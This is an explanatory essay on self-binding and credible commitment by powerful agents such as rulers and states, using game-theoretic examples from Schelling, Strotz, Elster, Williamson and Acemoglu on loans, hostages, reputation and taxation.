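# Self-binding by very powerful agents: why limiting one's own options can increase power

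## How can having fewer options leave an agent better off?

Self-binding means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. A king binds himself when he hands control of taxation to a parliament, a company when it signs a contract that a court will enforce, and a smoker when he leaves for a remote cabin without cigarettes. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have written about self-binding since the 1950s, largely to explain why anyone would do it. It is most puzzling in agents that are already very powerful, such as an absolute monarch, a dominant state or, perhaps one day, an AI system far more capable than people. Because such an agent can later do almost anything it likes, others may refuse to lend to it, work for it or trust it now. It may therefore get more of what it wants by giving up some of its freedom.

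An agent makes a commitment when it limits its own later choices so that others will act on the limit now. A commitment device is the arrangement that makes the limit hold, such as a court, a forfeit or the physical loss of an option.

Ordinary experience points the other way. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of the political theorist Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, starts from the presumption that people want more money, more possible jobs and earlier rewards, and grants that in most of everyday life the presumption is correct. The reasoning behind it is simple. A rational agent acting alone picks the best thing on the menu. If somebody adds an item, everything that was there before is still there, so at worst the agent ignores the addition. In symbols, if every option in the set S is also in the larger set T, then the best payoff available in T is at least as high as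 the best payoff available in S. (This assumes that reading a longer menu costs nothing, and that the agent's tastes stay the same between planning and choosing.)

An agent's payoff can depend on how others respond as well as on its own action. If others respond to the options they see available to the agent, adding options also changes their response. The agent still has its old options, but they may be worth less than before.

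### A loan that nobody makes

Suppose a lender has 10, which a ruler could borrow and turn into 20, perhaps by fitting out a trading fleet. The ruler could then repay 12 and keep 8, or keep all 20. No court can make him repay, the two will never deal again, and both know all this.

| What happens | Lender ends with | Ruler ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 0 |
| Loan, ruler repays | 12 | 8 |
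| Loan, ruler defaults | 0 | 20 |

The standard way to solve a game in which players move in turn is backward induction, which means working out what the last player to move would do, then using that to work out the move before it. Here the ruler moves last, and he would keep the 20 rather than settle for 8. The lender can foresee this, so he knows that he will end with nothing if he lends, and he keeps his 10. The ruler gets no loan and ends with 0.

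Without the option to default, the ruler can only repay. The lender therefore lends, since repayment brings 12 and not lending leaves 10. Losing his most profitable option leaves the ruler with 8 instead of nothing. The lender gains 2, and together they hold 20 instead of 10.

Economists call the unbound case a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. The ruler may sincerely promise to repay, but his promise is not credible. A promise or threat is credible only if its maker will have a reason to carry it out when the time comes, or will have no choice.

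A large enough forfeit works as well as removing the option to default. If the ruler loses some amount F by defaulting, he keeps 20 − F if he defaults and 8 if he repays, so he repays whenever F is more than 12, and never has to pay the forfeit. The lender doesn't need to be certain of repayment either. If he cares only about his average return and thinks the chance of default is q, he expects 12(1 − q) from lending, which is more than 10 as long as q is below one in six. Even a ruler who would repay therefore gets no loan if the lender thinks he is as likely to default as not.

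### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic version of the general argument. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, traces the idea to his time in graduate school, when he read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. The essay that resulted became famous as a contribution to nuclear strategy, but Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, warns against reading it that way, because Schelling wrote it before he joined the strategists at the RAND Corporation and was thinking mainly of bargaining over aid among allies.

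Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) begins with a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price within some range rather than lose the sale. Each knows this about the other, so logic alone doesn't determine which price they settle on. One of them can settle it by making it impossible for themselves to give way. Schelling sums this up by saying that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

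His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more is useless, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, and a higher price would be even worse, so his refusal to pay more is no longer a bluff. A seller who would rather accept $16,000 than keep the house will then sell at that price.

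Schelling acknowledges that the buyer's bet can fail. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, or refuse to sell out of spite. If the seller can't see and understand the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. To succeed, the buyer has to move first and change his own incentives irreversibly and in plain view.

Either side can bind itself, so it matters who does so first. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If each side there knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or reject it. Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on a division, and get nothing if they do not. If one binds himself to refuse anything under 99, the other must choose between 1 and 0, and takes the 1. If the second person had bound himself first, he would have got the 99. If both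 bind themselves this way at the same moment, or by letters that cross in the post, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

This is the same mechanism as in the loan, but self-binding does not always benefit both sides. The ruler's commitment created 10 that would not otherwise have existed and left the lender better off as well, whereas the commitment to 99 only transferred money from one side to the other and risked destroying the whole sum.

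Schelling objects to phrases like "bargaining strength" because they imply that wealth, intelligence or military force must help in bargaining, when in many situations they hurt. A government that cannot control its own balance of payments may receive aid that others would deny to a more capable one. Union leaders who have worked up their members over a $2 wage can truthfully tell management that they no longer have the power to settle for $1.60. An American negotiator bound by Congress can hold a position that a negotiator with full discretion would have to abandon. Schelling adds that agents differ in their opportunities to bind themselves, and that a democratic government may differ from a totalitarian one in its ability to let public opinion bind it. A very powerful agent may therefore have great force but few ways to bind itself.

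### Threats and promises

Schelling uses "threat" in a narrow sense, for a threat that its maker would have no wish to carry out, such as a long and costly strike over a few cents an hour. A country that says it will fight if attacked, and would want to anyway, is only reporting its incentives. By backward induction, the strike threat fails if the union remains free to back down. The employer knows that once he refuses the few cents, the union will be better off not striking, so he refuses. If the union has bound itself to strike, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end," as Schelling puts it, because the employer agrees to the raise and no strike takes place.

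He argues that people need a promise whenever an agreement leaves one of them with an incentive to cheat. In one of the games at the end of the essay, both players would gain from cooperating, but whoever moves first can be exploited by the other. Cooperation can begin only if at least one of them can bind himself, so that the other can safely go first. In the loan, likewise, the lender has to move first, so the ruler is the one who must be bound.

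A threat fails if its target can release the threatener from it, which is why the house buyer places his bet with a stranger whom he hopes the seller cannot reach. Letting the partner waive a promise does no harm, because the promise is made to him. If a threat works, its maker gives up nothing, since he never has to carry it out. A promise has to be kept even when it works, which costs the ruler 12 in the loan example.

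One legal example in Schelling's essay applies directly to rulers. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A company that its creditors can take to court can borrow, sign contracts and do business with people it might damage. If a lawsuit comes, the right looks like a liability, but without it there would have been no business to sue over. The ruler in the loan example lacks this right, and his immunity from the courts, which looks like a privilege, leaves him 8 worse off.

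Even a ruler who relies on threats may need to restrain himself, because some situations require a threat and a promise together. Another of Schelling's games has this structure, and it can be illustrated with a ruler who orders a merchant to bring out his hidden grain. If the merchant refuses, his payoff is 5 if the ruler does nothing and 1 if the ruler punishes him. If he obeys, his payoff is 3 if the ruler leaves him a share and 0 if the ruler takes everything. When the merchant believes the threat but expects the ruler to take everything, he compares 1 with 0, refuses, and is punished. A promise without the threat also fails, because he gets 5 by refusing and only 3 by obeying. He brings out the grain only when he believes both, since he then gets 3 by obeying and 1 by refusing. The threat works only if obeying leaves the merchant better off than refusing, which it doesn't if the ruler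 takes everything anyway.

The ability to bind oneself is itself an option, and an agent may be better off without it. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, but nobody can usefully threaten him over it either. If he had some way to commit himself to voting as told, a thug could demand that he use it.

### Two kinds of power

Whether self-binding increases power depends on which of two easily confused meanings "power" has. It can mean the power to take, which is the ability to seize or compel without the other side's consent, or the power to obtain cooperation, which is the ability to get what others must give willingly, such as loans, effort, investment or loyalty.

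The unbound ruler is free to take the 20 once it is in his hands, but this power is worth nothing to him because the 20 never arrives. When he gives up the option to default, his power to take shrinks and his power to obtain cooperation grows, so it would be misleading to call him simply weaker or simply stronger. A commitment to a threat works differently, because it adds to the power to compel and leaves the other side no better off than before.

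The ruler therefore gains by binding himself only because the lender can bury his money, send it abroad or simply decline to lend. If the ruler could seize the 10 at no cost and put it to the same use, he would have 20 and no reason to bind himself. If seizure is wasteful, because people hide their wealth or fight back, he does better bound only when force would bring in less than 8 after its costs. Reasoning about commitment can't establish how much force would bring in for a given ruler. That depends on how much of what he wants can be carried off, as gold in a vault can but a craftsman's best effort or an investment not yet made cannot.

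### Binding a later self

A second line of thought about self-binding, which began in the same years, concerns a person alone with a temptation. Its founding paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), opens with Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him fast and, if he begs for release, to tie him tighter. The economist Robert Strotz then asks whether someone who makes the best possible plan for the future will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected.

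A person who reconsiders a plan later will usually not keep to it. Suppose a man gives full weight to pleasures now, a weight of 0.5 to pleasures a year away and 0.45 to pleasures two years away. He can have 10 units of pleasure next year or 15 the year after. Today the 10 is worth 5 to him and the 15 is worth 6.75, so he plans to wait. A year later, the 10 is immediate and worth 10, while the 15 is still a year away and worth 7.5, so he takes the 10. He has changed his mind without learning anything new, because his weights depend on how far away each pleasure is. Strotz proves that people generally keep to their plans on reconsidering them only if the weights fall by the same proportion in every period, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25.

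Strotz says that a person who sees this coming can do one of two things. He can "precommit", which means closing off later options or arranging a penalty for his later self. Or he can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan that he will actually follow, which is backward induction with his future self as the other player. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. He finds it odd that people do not bind themselves more often, and his explanation is that they do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. The value of keeping options open is a reason against every commitment, including the ruler's.

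Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His Ulysses is weak and knows it. He is not fully rational, since a fully rational man would need no ropes, but he is not simply controlled by his desires either. Elster set conditions for what counts as binding oneself. The person must act at one time in order to make a certain choice more likely later, and the act must start some process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not qualify. Binding oneself must also be easier than resisting the temptation would have been. The book extended the idea from individuals to whole societies, but Elster later retracted that extension.

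Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, objects to the demand that self-binding rely on outside causes. His version of Ulysses is an office worker who decides to walk past a bar and go home to dinner, though he expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. Verbeek argues that the decision itself can make it rational to walk on, because people with limited time and fallible judgment need plans that they don't keep reconsidering. He may well be right about the walk home, but the argument is of little help to the ruler, because a lender cannot see whether the ruler has firmly decided or is only saying so.

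Self-restraint can depend on other people too. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) repeats a question he asks his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The ropes hold only because the crew follows the order Ulysses gave beforehand and ignores what he says at the mast. Fontaine describes how Schelling later connected self-restraint with bargaining. From the mid-1970s, Schelling applied his bargaining tactics to smoking and overeating, and treated a person as two selves in conflict.

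Still, the motives differ, and Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes them as strategic and nonstrategic precommitment. Ulysses fears that his wants will change. The ruler wants as much money as possible both before and after the loan, but beforehand he needs the lender's consent and afterwards he already has the money. Ulysses would want the ropes even if nobody outside the ship heard of them, whereas a ruler who secretly gave up the power to default would gain nothing, because the lender wouldn't know about it and would still keep his 10.

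## What makes a self-imposed limit hold, and what does it cost?

The lender in the loan example has to know about the ruler's limit before he lends the 10, and he has to believe that the ruler won't get out of it afterwards. About half a dozen devices serve this purpose, and they differ in how they hold the ruler and how he can escape them.

### Destroying an option

A ruler who can no longer default will repay whether or not he wants to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it an overwhelming military advantage, calls steps of this kind foreclosure guarantees. They would make it difficult or impossible for the country to overrun its rivals, even if it later wanted to. The paper contrasts them with costly signals, which leave the option in place and either change what the country would lose by using it or show rivals that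 the country doesn't want to use it.

An agent can escape a self-imposed limit by rebuilding what it destroyed or by finding a substitute. If a king burns his warships, the limit lasts about as long as it takes him to build new ones, which is less time if he is rich.

### Posting a hostage

An agent can also keep the option but post a hostage, which is something it will lose if it uses the option. As Raub (2009) shows in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the hostage must be worth more to its owner than he would gain by cheating, which for the ruler again means more than 12. In Raub's main example, the hostage is a house that a new employee buys near his job, so that his employer can spend money on training him without fearing that he will soon leave. Nobody holds the house, and no court needs to know about it. Raub also retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would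 free his victim if he could be sure that the victim wouldn't go to the police. The victim can reassure him by committing a crime in front of him, which the kidnapper could then use for blackmail.

The economist Oliver Williamson brought hostages into the study of business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He thought the commitments people make to support an exchange were arguably more fundamental than the threats they make against rivals. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he blamed the neglect of such commitments on the convenient assumption that courts enforce promises expertly and cheaply.

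The book has a model that explains why a buyer would voluntarily offer a hostage. Suppose a supplier must sink 12 into special equipment before he can fill an order, and then spend 20 making the goods. By the delivery date, the goods are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer, and competition keeps the supplier's average profit at zero. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge 40. The buyer then takes delivery 60% of the time, and the supplier's margin of 20 on those sales just covers his equipment. If the buyer instead offers a hostage of 12, which he forfeits to the supplier if he cancels, the price falls to 32. He now takes delivery whenever the goods are worth more than 20, because any loss on the purchase is smaller than the 12 he would forfeit by cancelling. His average gain, after subtracting forfeits, rises from 18 to 20.

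Once the supplier can collect a forfeit, however, he may try to provoke a cancellation. *The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, describes the traditional remedy, which is to hand over something precious to the giver but useless to the holder, such as an eldest son. Williamson imagines a king who has to give one of his two daughters as a hostage. He loves them equally, but one is ugly. If the hostage only has to prove that the king is serious, he should send the ugly daughter, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

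A hostage that is useless to the holder best protects the giver from the holder, but it gives the holder the least protection against default, because the giver can buy it back cheaply. Suppose the ruler borrows 20 and gives the lender an heirloom that the ruler values at 13 and the lender values at nothing. The ruler defaults, keeps the 20, and offers to buy the heirloom back. The lender would accept any sum and the ruler would pay up to 13, so if they split the difference the lender gets 6.50, which is less than he lent. If the lender could have sold the heirloom for 13, he would have accepted nothing less.

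Whoever holds a hostage may also misjudge what the hostage is worth. As Friedman tells it, during England's twelfth-century civil war the baron John Marshal promised King Stephen that he would surrender Newbury Castle if no help came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. Marshal used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen didn't kill William, partly because he would have gained nothing by it. His threat was therefore no more credible than Marshal's promise.

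A hostage can also be too valuable. Raub extends his model to cases where an honest person fails through bad luck and still loses the hostage. Suppose one in ten of the ruler's fleets sinks, leaving him unable to repay. He gains 8 from each of the other nine, an average of 7.2 per fleet. He will therefore refuse to post a forfeit above 72, because a one-in-ten chance of losing it would mean an average loss of more than 7.2.

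### Staking a reputation

A ruler who expects to borrow again may not need to hand anything over. Suppose he and the lender can repeat the loan every year, and that after a single default nobody ever lends to him again. Let δ be his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one year from now is worth today. If he always repays, he gets

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).

If he defaults, he gets 20 once and nothing afterwards. Repaying is at least as good when 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, which requires δ to be at least 0.6.

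The discount factor has to reflect both ordinary impatience and the risk that there will be no next year. A ruler who values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, but has only a 60% chance of still being on the throne then, has an effective δ of 0.54, which is too low to stop him defaulting. If everyone knows which year will be the last, he defaults in that year whatever his δ. The lender therefore won't lend in the last year, so the ruler has nothing to lose by defaulting the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the lender never lends at all.

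Reputation also depends on whether lenders learn of a default and how long they then refuse to lend. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which includes a short review of commitment devices, names accurate monitoring and patient players as the two requirements. If there is only a 50% chance that later lenders hear of a default, the ruler needs a δ of at least 0.75. If they all hear of it but forgive him after one year without a loan, he will default however patient he is, because he gains 12 and loses less than 8. Lenders are tempted to forgive because both they and the ruler would be better off starting again.

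An unusually large gain can also lead someone to break a commitment they have kept for years to protect their reputation. For a ruler with a δ of 0.9, all future loans together are worth 72 today. If one year's loan is ten times the usual size, he defaults because he gains 120 by doing so, more than the future loans are worth to him.

### Relying on other people

A third way to hold an agent to a limit is to give the decision to someone else. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters instructing the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if a strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, use these letters of last resort as an example of a strategy that carries itself out. Retaliation would by then be pointless, and a prime minister deciding at that moment might well not order it,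 but nobody would be left to recall the letter. In less extreme cases, the agent can recall, replace or bribe the person it has appointed. That person may also have their own interests. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who exploit what they know, which makes many standard auction designs unworkable unless something binds the auctioneer too.

An agent can also submit to an enforcer stronger than itself, such as a court. Williamson quotes Hobbes's conclusion that men keep their covenants only if some coercive power compels them, but he doubts that courts can do as much as lawyers and economists tend to assume. No contract covers everything that might happen, and a party who wants to escape will look for gaps. The Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company allowed for this in a 32-year coal contract. They agreed that a price more than 10% away from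 the market price would count as a hardship, and that they would then have sixty days to agree on a remedy before going to arbitration. In effect, they committed themselves to a procedure because they couldn't foresee the right price. A ruler must also find a court that he cannot overrule.

Where no such court exists, the agent can strengthen the people it might cheat. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, explains medieval merchant guilds this way. A ruler who robs one foreign merchant loses that merchant's future business, which may be worth less than the stolen goods. If the merchant belongs to a guild that can call all its members away, the ruler loses the business of every one of them. On this account, rulers encouraged guilds and granted them rights because they wanted merchants to believe their promises. Trade rose when guilds formed, which counts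 against the rival view that they were simply cartels, since cartels should have reduced trade. It is weaker evidence for the paper's account, because trade might have risen without guilds. A ruler can try to escape the arrangement by buying off some members. Members may also misuse their power, and many guilds that survived after states could protect merchants without them ended up using their position to extract money.

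### Does the other side have to see it?

Whichever device the ruler chooses, he has to bind himself first, irreversibly and in plain view, like Schelling's house buyer. The limit has to be hard to undo, both for the ruler alone and for the ruler and the lender acting together, since the heirloom failed only because both sides preferred a new bargain to the old one. Game theorists have argued for decades about how clearly the lender has to see the limit.

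Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses all advantage if there is even a slight chance that the second mover will misread the first move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. If the players are two firms, the leader builds either a large or a normal factory, and the follower builds either a small or a normal one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

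| | Follower builds small | Follower builds normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither can see what the other is building, the leader builds a normal factory, which earns him 1 more than a large one whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also builds a normal one, so the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's factory before deciding, the leader builds a large one, the follower responds with a small one, and the leader gets 5.

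Suppose that the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred, and that she is certain he builds a large factory. If she sees a normal one, she will assume she misread it and still build a small one. But then the leader can get 6 by building a normal factory, so he won't build a large one. The only equilibrium in which neither of them randomises is the one where both build normal factories, just as they would if the follower couldn't see the leader's choice at all. The loan has the same problem. A lender who is certain that the ruler always binds himself will ignore any sign that he hasn't, so the ruler can skip the binding and take the 20.

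Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out random choices. In another equilibrium of the example, the leader builds a large factory 99 times out of 100. When the follower sees a normal factory, the chance that he built one equals the chance that she misread a large one, so she has no reason to ignore what she sees. She responds with a normal factory about half the time, just enough to keep the leader from cheating more often, and he gets 4.99 on average. Turocy finds that a high-commitment equilibrium like this exists as long as the follower reads the signal correctly at least three times out of four. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in nearly all games, including those with many players, at least one outcome of perfectly visible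 commitment survives a little noise.

A small charge for observing the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise does. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games such a charge leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing, because a follower who is already certain what the leader has done won't pay to check. Randomising doesn't restore the leader's advantage in these games, but allowing for players who sometimes make mistakes does.

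All of these negative results depend on the follower being completely certain about the leader before she looks. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point this out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* and argue that real people almost never have such certainty. Any doubt about the leader's preferences or good sense gives the follower a reason to look, which gives the leader a reason to commit. Experiments mostly support them. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) had people play four versions of a game like Bagwell's in which the signals varied in reliability, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, second movers tended to take a slightly noisy signal at face value. They also report an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy in which commitment kept its value when looking was cheap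 and lost it when looking was expensive.

A little noise in what the lender sees is probably harmless to the ruler. If the lender acts on what he sees and is right 99 times out of 100, the ruler gets 7.92 on average by binding himself and 0.20 otherwise. Expensive inspection is a more serious problem, because the lender may skip it.

### What binding costs

An agent that has bound itself can't adapt when circumstances change. Suppose an enemy invades in one year out of ten, and a ruler who has to repay 12 during an invasion is defeated and loses another 100. His binding promise is then worth 8 − 10, or −2, on average, and he would do better without the loan. Excusing him from repayment during an invasion would solve this, and the lender would still get back 10.8 on average for his 10. But this works only if the lender or an arbitrator can tell a real invasion from an invented one. The other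 side may also take advantage of the lost flexibility. Once Raub's employee has bought the house, he can't move as easily for a better job.

*The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies a leader who can rule out only certain sets of actions and remains free to choose among the rest. Depending on which sets she can rule out, this partial ability to commit can leave her worse off than having none.

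Self-binding is also dangerous when both sides do it. If two people each insist on 99 out of 100, both get nothing. Making the commitments conditional doesn't necessarily help, because, as *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) points out, two conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose one country has bound itself to arm if and only if its neighbour arms, while the neighbour has bound itself to arm if and only if the first country does not. They cannot both keep their commitments, so at least one of them was not really bound. The paper avoids the contradiction by assuming that the players commit in a fixed order, but rivals who act in secret may have no such order.

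Conditional commitments are also well suited to extortion, which is what Harrenstein and colleagues call the best set of commitments that players can make in turn. With two players, the first to commit picks his favourite outcome, promises to do his part in it, and threatens to answer anything else in whatever way hurts the other player most. If the other player would still rather disobey, the first tries his next favourite outcome. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that being the first to commit conditionally never hurts in two-player games, although it sometimes does with three players.

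Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game in which one player can keep a coin or give it to a second player, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitment, the first player keeps the coin, because the second player would not start a war over it. If the second player has visibly arranged for the war to start automatically unless he gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

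A threat can harm someone other than the person who receives it. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), a study of cryptocurrency exchanges, the same two researchers compare the miners who process an exchange's transactions to vendors selling identical popsicles along a boardwalk, and the exchange's users to their customers. If a popsicle loses a tenth of its value to a customer with every vendor he walks past, competition stops the first vendor from charging more than a tenth of what it is worth. But if the first vendor commits to undercutting any rival who refuses to charge more than he does, the rivals raise their prices and he can charge the customer the full value. Landis and Schwartzbach think that no blockchain can yet support this attack in practice, but that miners would have every reason to use it if one could.

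Being able to commit also makes an agent a better target. In another of their examples, an enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the new prime minister writes a letter ordering retaliation, and its spies will read the letter. The prime minister must now either provoke an attack by ordering retaliation or leave the country undefended by forbidding it. She would be safer if nobody could read her letters.

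Lenders may have mixed feelings about a ruler who finds a perfect way to bind himself, since he could use it for threats as well as promises. A hostage held by the lender is safer in this respect, because the lender would never use it to enforce a threat against himself. But the lender must be able to keep hold of it. Most self-binding devices similarly depend on people the agent cannot overpower.

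| Device | Needs an enforcer stronger than the agent? | Needs a partner able to punish the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying an option | No | No |
| Forfeit or hostage | Only if someone has to collect it from the agent by force | Yes, if the partner holds it; no, if the loss happens by itself, as with the employee's house |
| Reputation | No | Yes, by refusing to deal with the agent again |
| Handing over the decision | No, but the agent must be unable to overrule the person it appoints | No |
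| Outside enforcer | Yes | No |
| Giving the other side the means to punish | No | Yes |

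## Why are promises from the powerful hard to believe?

A ruler cannot get a loan by signing a contract that a court will enforce, as a merchant could, because the judges and bailiffs who would have to collect from him work for him. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) argues that this lack of outside enforcement is a main reason countries so often have policies that make them poorer than they need to be.

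### The bargain that nobody can enforce

The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase's claim that people will bargain their way to the most productive arrangement, whoever held the rights at the start, if those rights are clear and agreements cost nothing to make and enforce. For example, if a factory's smoke does more damage to a laundry than a filter would cost, either the factory or the laundry will pay for the filter.

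By the same reasoning, even a greedy ruler should choose good policies. Suppose his country produces 100 a year and he takes 60. It would produce 200 if people felt sure of keeping some of what they made. If he promised to take only 100 and they believed him, he would be 40 better off and his subjects would have 100 instead of 40. Acemoglu asks why rulers and subjects so often fail to strike bargains like this.

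Acemoglu's answer is that the subjects, like the lender, have to do their part first, and the ruler can then take all of the 200. They could instead offer him a pension of 100 a year to give up his power, but once he has given it up, he cannot make them pay. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem, because neither the ruler nor his subjects can make a binding promise. In his model, if either promise were enforceable, the country would produce as much as it can, and bargaining strength would affect only how the two sides divide the gains.

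A policy that looks bad may also suit a country's circumstances, or its leaders may sincerely believe in it. Acemoglu's main evidence against both explanations comes from places that started out similar. When Korea was divided, its people shared a language and a culture, and the North had almost four times as much heavy industry as the South. Income per person was about $770 in both in 1950, but by about 1990 it was $8,704 in the South and $2,841 in the North. The North's leaders may have believed in central planning at first, but Acemoglu thinks that by the 1980s or 1990s they could see it was failing and continued it because it kept them in power. He also points out that English Puritans founded both Massachusetts, which he cites as an example of good institutions, and a Caribbean colony that lived on slavery and piracy.

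These cases are good evidence that rulers knowingly keep wasteful policies, but weaker evidence that they do so because promises can't be enforced. Acemoglu accepts that other obstacles may matter too.

### What binding is worth to a ruler

A small model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how the problem depends on the ruler's strength. Suppose that subjects who put in effort e harvest e units of grain, and that the effort costs them e²/2, so that each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The ruler takes a share t of the harvest. The subjects therefore choose the effort that maximises

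(1 − t)e − e²/2,

which is e = 1 − t. The ruler's revenue is his share times the harvest, or t(1 − t). If he can bind himself before the planting, he does best with t = 1/2, which brings in 0.25. With a higher share he would lose more through the smaller harvest than he gained.

An unbound ruler decides how much to take after the harvest, when taking more can no longer reduce the effort that went into it. He therefore takes the largest share he can. This share, p, measures his power to take, and may be less than 1 because people can hide some of their grain. His subjects foresee this and put in an effort of only 1 − p, which produces a harvest of 1 − p, so he gets p(1 − p). A ruler who can take 90% of the harvest gets 0.09, and one who can take all of it gets nothing, because nobody plants.

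For any p above 1/2, binding himself to take half is therefore worth

1/4 − p(1 − p) = (p − 1/2)²

to the ruler. This is only 0.01 if he can take 60%, but 0.25 if he can take everything. A ruler who can't take more than half gains nothing by binding himself, because his weakness already reassures his subjects. The subjects benefit from the limit as well. If a ruler who could take 90% binds himself to take half, their own payoff, after subtracting the cost of their effort, rises from 0.005 to 0.125.

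### When the ruler has a reputation to lose

Now suppose that there is a harvest every year. The subjects trust the ruler to take half as long as he has always done so, but after one breach they expect him to take p for ever. In the year of the breach he takes p of a harvest of 1/2. As with the yearly loan, he keeps his word if doing so is worth at least as much as taking more once and living with the distrust:

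(1/4)/(1 − δ) ≥ p/2 + δp(1 − p)/(1 − δ).

For p above 1/2, this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(2p).

| Largest share he can take (p) | Yearly revenue if subjects distrust him | One-off gain from a breach | Yearly loss afterwards | Lowest δ at which he keeps his word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

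In this model, a stronger ruler needs less patience to keep his word. He can take more by breaking it, but he loses even more afterwards. Subjects who distrust a ruler stop working altogether if he can take everything, but they work almost as hard as before if he can take only 60%, because they are sure to keep the other 40%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ruler has no income without his subjects. If he could live well on other income once they stopped working, he would lose less from their distrust.

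Acemoglu's model also has a yearly harvest, but his citizens can switch to less productive work that the ruler cannot tax. In an illustrative case, full investment in taxable work produces 1 a year and leaves the citizens 0.5 after their costs but before tax, while untaxed work leaves them 0.25. The ruler can therefore tax them at most 0.25 a year before they switch, or he can seize the 1 and get nothing from them afterwards. (He also has some income from natural resources, but he receives it in either case.) He chooses the yearly tax if 0.25/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least 0.75.

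If the untaxed work left the citizens 0.4, the ruler could charge only 0.1 a year and would need a δ of 0.9. A good alternative protects the citizens if he betrays them, but it also makes betrayal more likely because their cooperation is worth less to him.

A 20% yearly risk of losing his throne to a rival makes the ruler's promise harder to believe, because it lowers his discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.72. He would then seize the proceeds of full investment. The two sides can still cooperate on a smaller scale, because there is less to seize. With these numbers, he can be trusted with up to about 73% of full investment.

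Citizens as a group must avoid investing so much that the ruler gives in to temptation, but no single farmer has a reason to hold back, since one farm hardly affects the total. If everyone pays the same fixed tax, each farmer keeps whatever extra he produces, so all of them invest fully and the arrangement collapses. A tax that rises with income prevents this by making investment less attractive. Acemoglu suggests this may explain some taxes that look wasteful, though he says it isn't clear how much it matters in practice.

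A ruler has less reason to keep his word if he may lose power whatever he does, and more if he is likely to lose it only when he breaks his word. In an extension of the model, citizens can try to remove a ruler at little loss to themselves after he has set the tax. They leave an honest ruler alone, since his successor would tax them the same, but they try to remove one who seizes everything. If the attempt would succeed half the time, and success would cost him the year's takings, the δ he needs to keep his word falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This leaves out his income from natural resources, which would lower the required δ further.

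### Olson's stationary bandit

Many rulers whom nobody could remove or take to court have still stopped well short of taking everything. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), after reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his people heavily but also fought the bandits who raided them, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because Feng was robbing them too, and did so continuously.

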